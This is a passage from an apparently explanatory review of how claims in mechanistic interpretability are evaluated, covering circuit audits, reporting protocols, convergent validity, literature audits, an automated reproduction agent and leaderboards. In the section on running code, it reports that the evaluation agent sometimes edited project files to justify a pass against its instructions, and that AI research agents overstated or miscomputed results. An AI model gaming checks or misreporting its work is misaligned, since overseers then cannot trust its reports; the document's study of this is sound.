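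Other studies fill some of the gaps listed in the audit, though their results don't always support the claim. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small reuses the circuit on variants of the prompt. Makelov and colleagues flipped most answers by patching a single learned direction, which is relevant to the audit's criticism that nobody had steered the circuit. But the number of heads carrying the answer differs between training runs, and the circuit's recovery is much lower with values from another prompt than with averages. Even if all this evidence were favourable, the tier would stay the same, because the next tier requires specificity.

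The audit also contains mistakes, so the framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a source of answers. The audit reports that ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 87%, but 87% is the share that remains when everything except the circuit is ablated. It gives the effect of removing head 9.9 alone as about 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with the drop of only 5%, or about 0.2, that Wang and colleagues found after ablating all three Name Mover Heads. It also passes the claim on whether the evidence matches the level of description, but later notes that no valid evidence supports the algorithmic level at which the claim is made.

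A more careful assessment would judge two claims separately. The first is that the 26 heads produce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. There is causal evidence for this on the prompts Wang and colleagues used, but specificity and reliability are unaddressed. The second is that the three Name Mover Heads copy names. This claim rests on direct tests of what those heads do, so doubts about the boundary of the circuit don't affect it.

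### A protocol

An assessment also depends on which tests the researchers ran and which they chose to report. Barez and colleagues recommend a protocol with five steps:

1. Specify the model, the layers and the behaviour, with a set of test prompts and a definition of success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, principal components, single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes.
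3. Apply the method with different random seeds and hyperparameters.
4. Compute metrics for all five dimensions of their framework, from attribution faithfulness to human interpretability.
5. Report all five, along with failures, unexplained behaviour and comparisons with the baselines.

The protocol has no rule for weighing the dimensions against each other, so its result is also a profile. But it does prevent selective reporting. A paper that followed it could not report circuit A's sufficiency of 0.90 and leave out its stability of 0.40.

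Barez and colleagues list several limits of their protocol. Other formulas could be just as appropriate as theirs, and a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Human studies are slow, expensive and subjective. The full evaluation may also take too much compute for large models. Testing a method and its four baselines with three seeds and three settings takes 45 runs for a single behaviour, not counting the human studies. Researchers who can't run all of it must choose what to omit, and the protocol doesn't rank its parts by priority. Specificity and a null baseline seem good candidates to keep, since leaving them out causes many of the problems in the cases above.

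Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a different pipeline that puts more weight on timing. Researchers first derive a prediction from the claimed mechanism and register it before they generate the test data. They then intervene at several strengths, with controls, and finally test whether the claim holds on unfamiliar inputs. Registration addresses a weakness in the five steps, which allow a researcher to report every metric and still choose the interpretation after seeing the results.

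### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement among several instruments counts in a claim's favor in both profiles and protocols, but how much it should count depends on whether the instruments could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an instrument supports 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. One positive result raises that probability to 82%. A positive result from a second instrument, equally accurate but with independent errors, raises it to 95%. If the second instrument always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 82%.

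In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to detect shared errors. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and compare every pair of results. Results for the same trait should agree across methods (*convergent validity*), and results for different traits should agree much less (*discriminant validity*). If a method gives similar results for every trait, those results probably reflect the method rather than the traits.

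For circuits, the traits could be the Mary-and-John task and the Greater-Than task, and the methods could be activation patching and an analysis of the weights. Patching results depend on the choice of replacement value, whereas weight analysis uses no replacement but may pick out a structure that the model rarely uses. The four combinations of task and method give six pairs to compare. Mechanistic Validity gives a value for only one pair, an estimated overlap of 0.61 between the heads that the two methods select for the Mary-and-John task, and notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison of this kind.

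Even if the 0.61 is right, how to interpret it depends on the missing cells. If the heads that patching selected for the two tasks overlapped by 0.65, both methods might be selecting heads that matter for every task. If that overlap were 0.10, the 0.61 would be good evidence that the methods had found something specific to the names task.

Mechanistic Validity reserves "convergence" for agreement between methods that fail in different ways, and counts a second run of one method with other hyperparameters as replication. By this standard, much apparent agreement in circuit research is weak evidence. ACDC, edge attribution patching and EAP-IG typically all rely on activations from corrupted prompts, so a badly chosen prompt can mislead all three. The tests of the Name Mover Heads come closer to convergence, because Wang and colleagues combined path patching with a check of what the heads' own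 matrices do to a name.

Disagreement between instruments can also be informative. Mechanistic Validity reports that, in its own experiments, weight analysis and attribution patching selected almost entirely different components. It recommends publishing such a result instead of dropping one of the instruments. The disagreement may mean that one instrument is flawed, that each responds to something real, or that the claim is too vague to determine which components should count.

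Metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) agree more when the SAEs are very different than when they are similar. Chanin compared how different metrics rank the same SAEs. For four SAEs that differed greatly in design or sparsity, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For variants of one design that differed in a single setting, it was 0.08. Two versions of the same probing test, one using a single latent and the other using ten, had a correlation of −0.4. The variants may be about equally good, in which case the rankings mostly reflect noise, so the low average doesn't prove that the metrics measure different things. Either way, averaging the metrics does little to help a researcher choose between similar SAEs, and their agreement on dissimilar SAEs is no reason to trust them for that choice.

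Circuit faithfulness scores can agree and all be wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, all three scores ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 8.5% of comparisons on the four published tasks. KL divergence alone was wrong in 18% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the ablation. If the other two scores were wrong equally often but independently, all three would be wrong together in only about 3%. The excess is unsurprising, because the scores are three measurements of the same runs of the same ablated circuit, and any distortion from the ablation affects all of them.

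The losses from such shared errors were mostly small for circuits found by search methods, where 144 of 1,354 cases involved a gap of at least five percentage points in held-out performance. Losses were larger for circuits the researchers made by editing published ones, where 2,378 of 5,809 shared errors reached that size. A fourth score computed from the same runs would add little compared with a different ablation or a test that leaves the circuit's surroundings intact.

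### Audits of the literature

Few papers state the assumptions that their conclusions depend on, according to an audit in *Position*, the May 2026 paper that lists the assumptions behind activation patching. It covers ten well-known papers, including that of Wang and colleagues, and codes each on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|
| A: Does the abstract make a causal claim, and on what basis? | None explicit with a stated basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
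| B: Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| C: Does the paper test whether an assumption is false? | None fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
| D: Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold before data can support a causal conclusion. Dimension D concerns papers that use a good score, such as high faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating these assumptions. The two papers that kept the score separate from the causal claim were both written to expose failures in existing methods. The audit covers ten papers that its author chose deliberately and coded alone, so the tallies show that the gap exists in prominent work but not how common it is.

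A follow-up in which two coders assessed 30 papers is weaker evidence than it seems. They found no paper with a dedicated section on assumptions, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would be unlikely to contain such a section. They often disagreed on the other dimensions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for dimension B and 0.43 for D. The number of papers that substituted a metric for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements were settled.

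The proposed remedy is a disclosure rule that would require a paper to state in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, the paper would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and discuss what follows if the assumption fails. The paper proposing the rule concedes that such sections could become boilerplate.

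Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that review should continue after publication. They start from the two contradictory explanations of one algorithmic task mentioned earlier. Both had passed peer review before a third paper showed that each was partly right but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and corrections too small to fill a paper. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines, such as running every method on a null baseline or testing on random slices of data instead of chosen examples.

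Lan and colleagues also want tools that trace each claim to the evidence and other claims it depends on, and that lower its estimated probability when one of those fails. This would bring back the single number, but readers could trace it to its sources. The probabilities would still need starting values and weights, and Lan and colleagues leave the final judgement to people. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines that set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. The platform has no users yet, and researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, so it is unknown whether enough of them would take part.

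### Running the code

A checklist filled in from a paper's text can't reveal that the code differs from what the paper describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 projects, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI research agents. Of those 20, half were replications of published work and half were answers to open questions.

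Someone who read only the report would miss some of the faults. In one replication, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's logits and the model's, but had computed it on only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. Another agent, replicating the Mary-and-John study, concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference. A human-written project lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

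Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its agreement with the experts was above 80% on every dimension. Agreement averaged about 45% for versions of the system that could not run the code or could read only the report. Experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually needed less than 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by people.

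The comparison favours the system somewhat. The system evaluated each project three times, and a failure found in any run counted, whereas a single expert reviewed each project once. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and some of the 51 extra failures came from a stricter reading of the checklist, for example on whether repeated code is redundant. Over 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so that figure is weak evidence about published research.

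The system also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and had a separate agent check its replications. They suggest that automated checks handle execution, while people judge novelty, framing and scope. A result that passes the automated checks can be reproduced, but it may still be an artefact of the ablation.

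### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks methods by their scores on a shared test. The main argument for using one is that it fixes choices that would otherwise make results impossible to compare. Separate circuit studies tend to use different ablation methods, whereas every entry in MIB's circuit track is scored with the same prompts, replacement values and formulas. MIB's private test set also makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. A shared test also exposes disappointing results that a method's developers might not look for, such as the finding that SAE latents were no better than plain coordinates for locating causal variables.

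The argument against ranking is that it turns small differences into winners and losers, and researchers then build on the winners. Chanin describes how noisy SAE metrics can lead researchers to pursue changes that only appear to be improvements and to miss real ones. On MIB's names task, some methods are almost tied, and the area measures that decide the ranking give little weight to small circuits. Methods that optimise faithfulness directly would also tend to select circuits that happen to tolerate the ablation, because those circuits score higher on faithfulness.

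A leaderboard could fix some of these problems by requiring several runs per method, showing a tie when the difference between two methods is smaller than the noise, and keeping each metric in its own column so that readers can apply their own weights. It would still rank methods by their average results over a set of tasks. This ranking helps a researcher choose a method, but a claim about a particular circuit needs evidence about that circuit, because the top-ranked method may have failed on the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.
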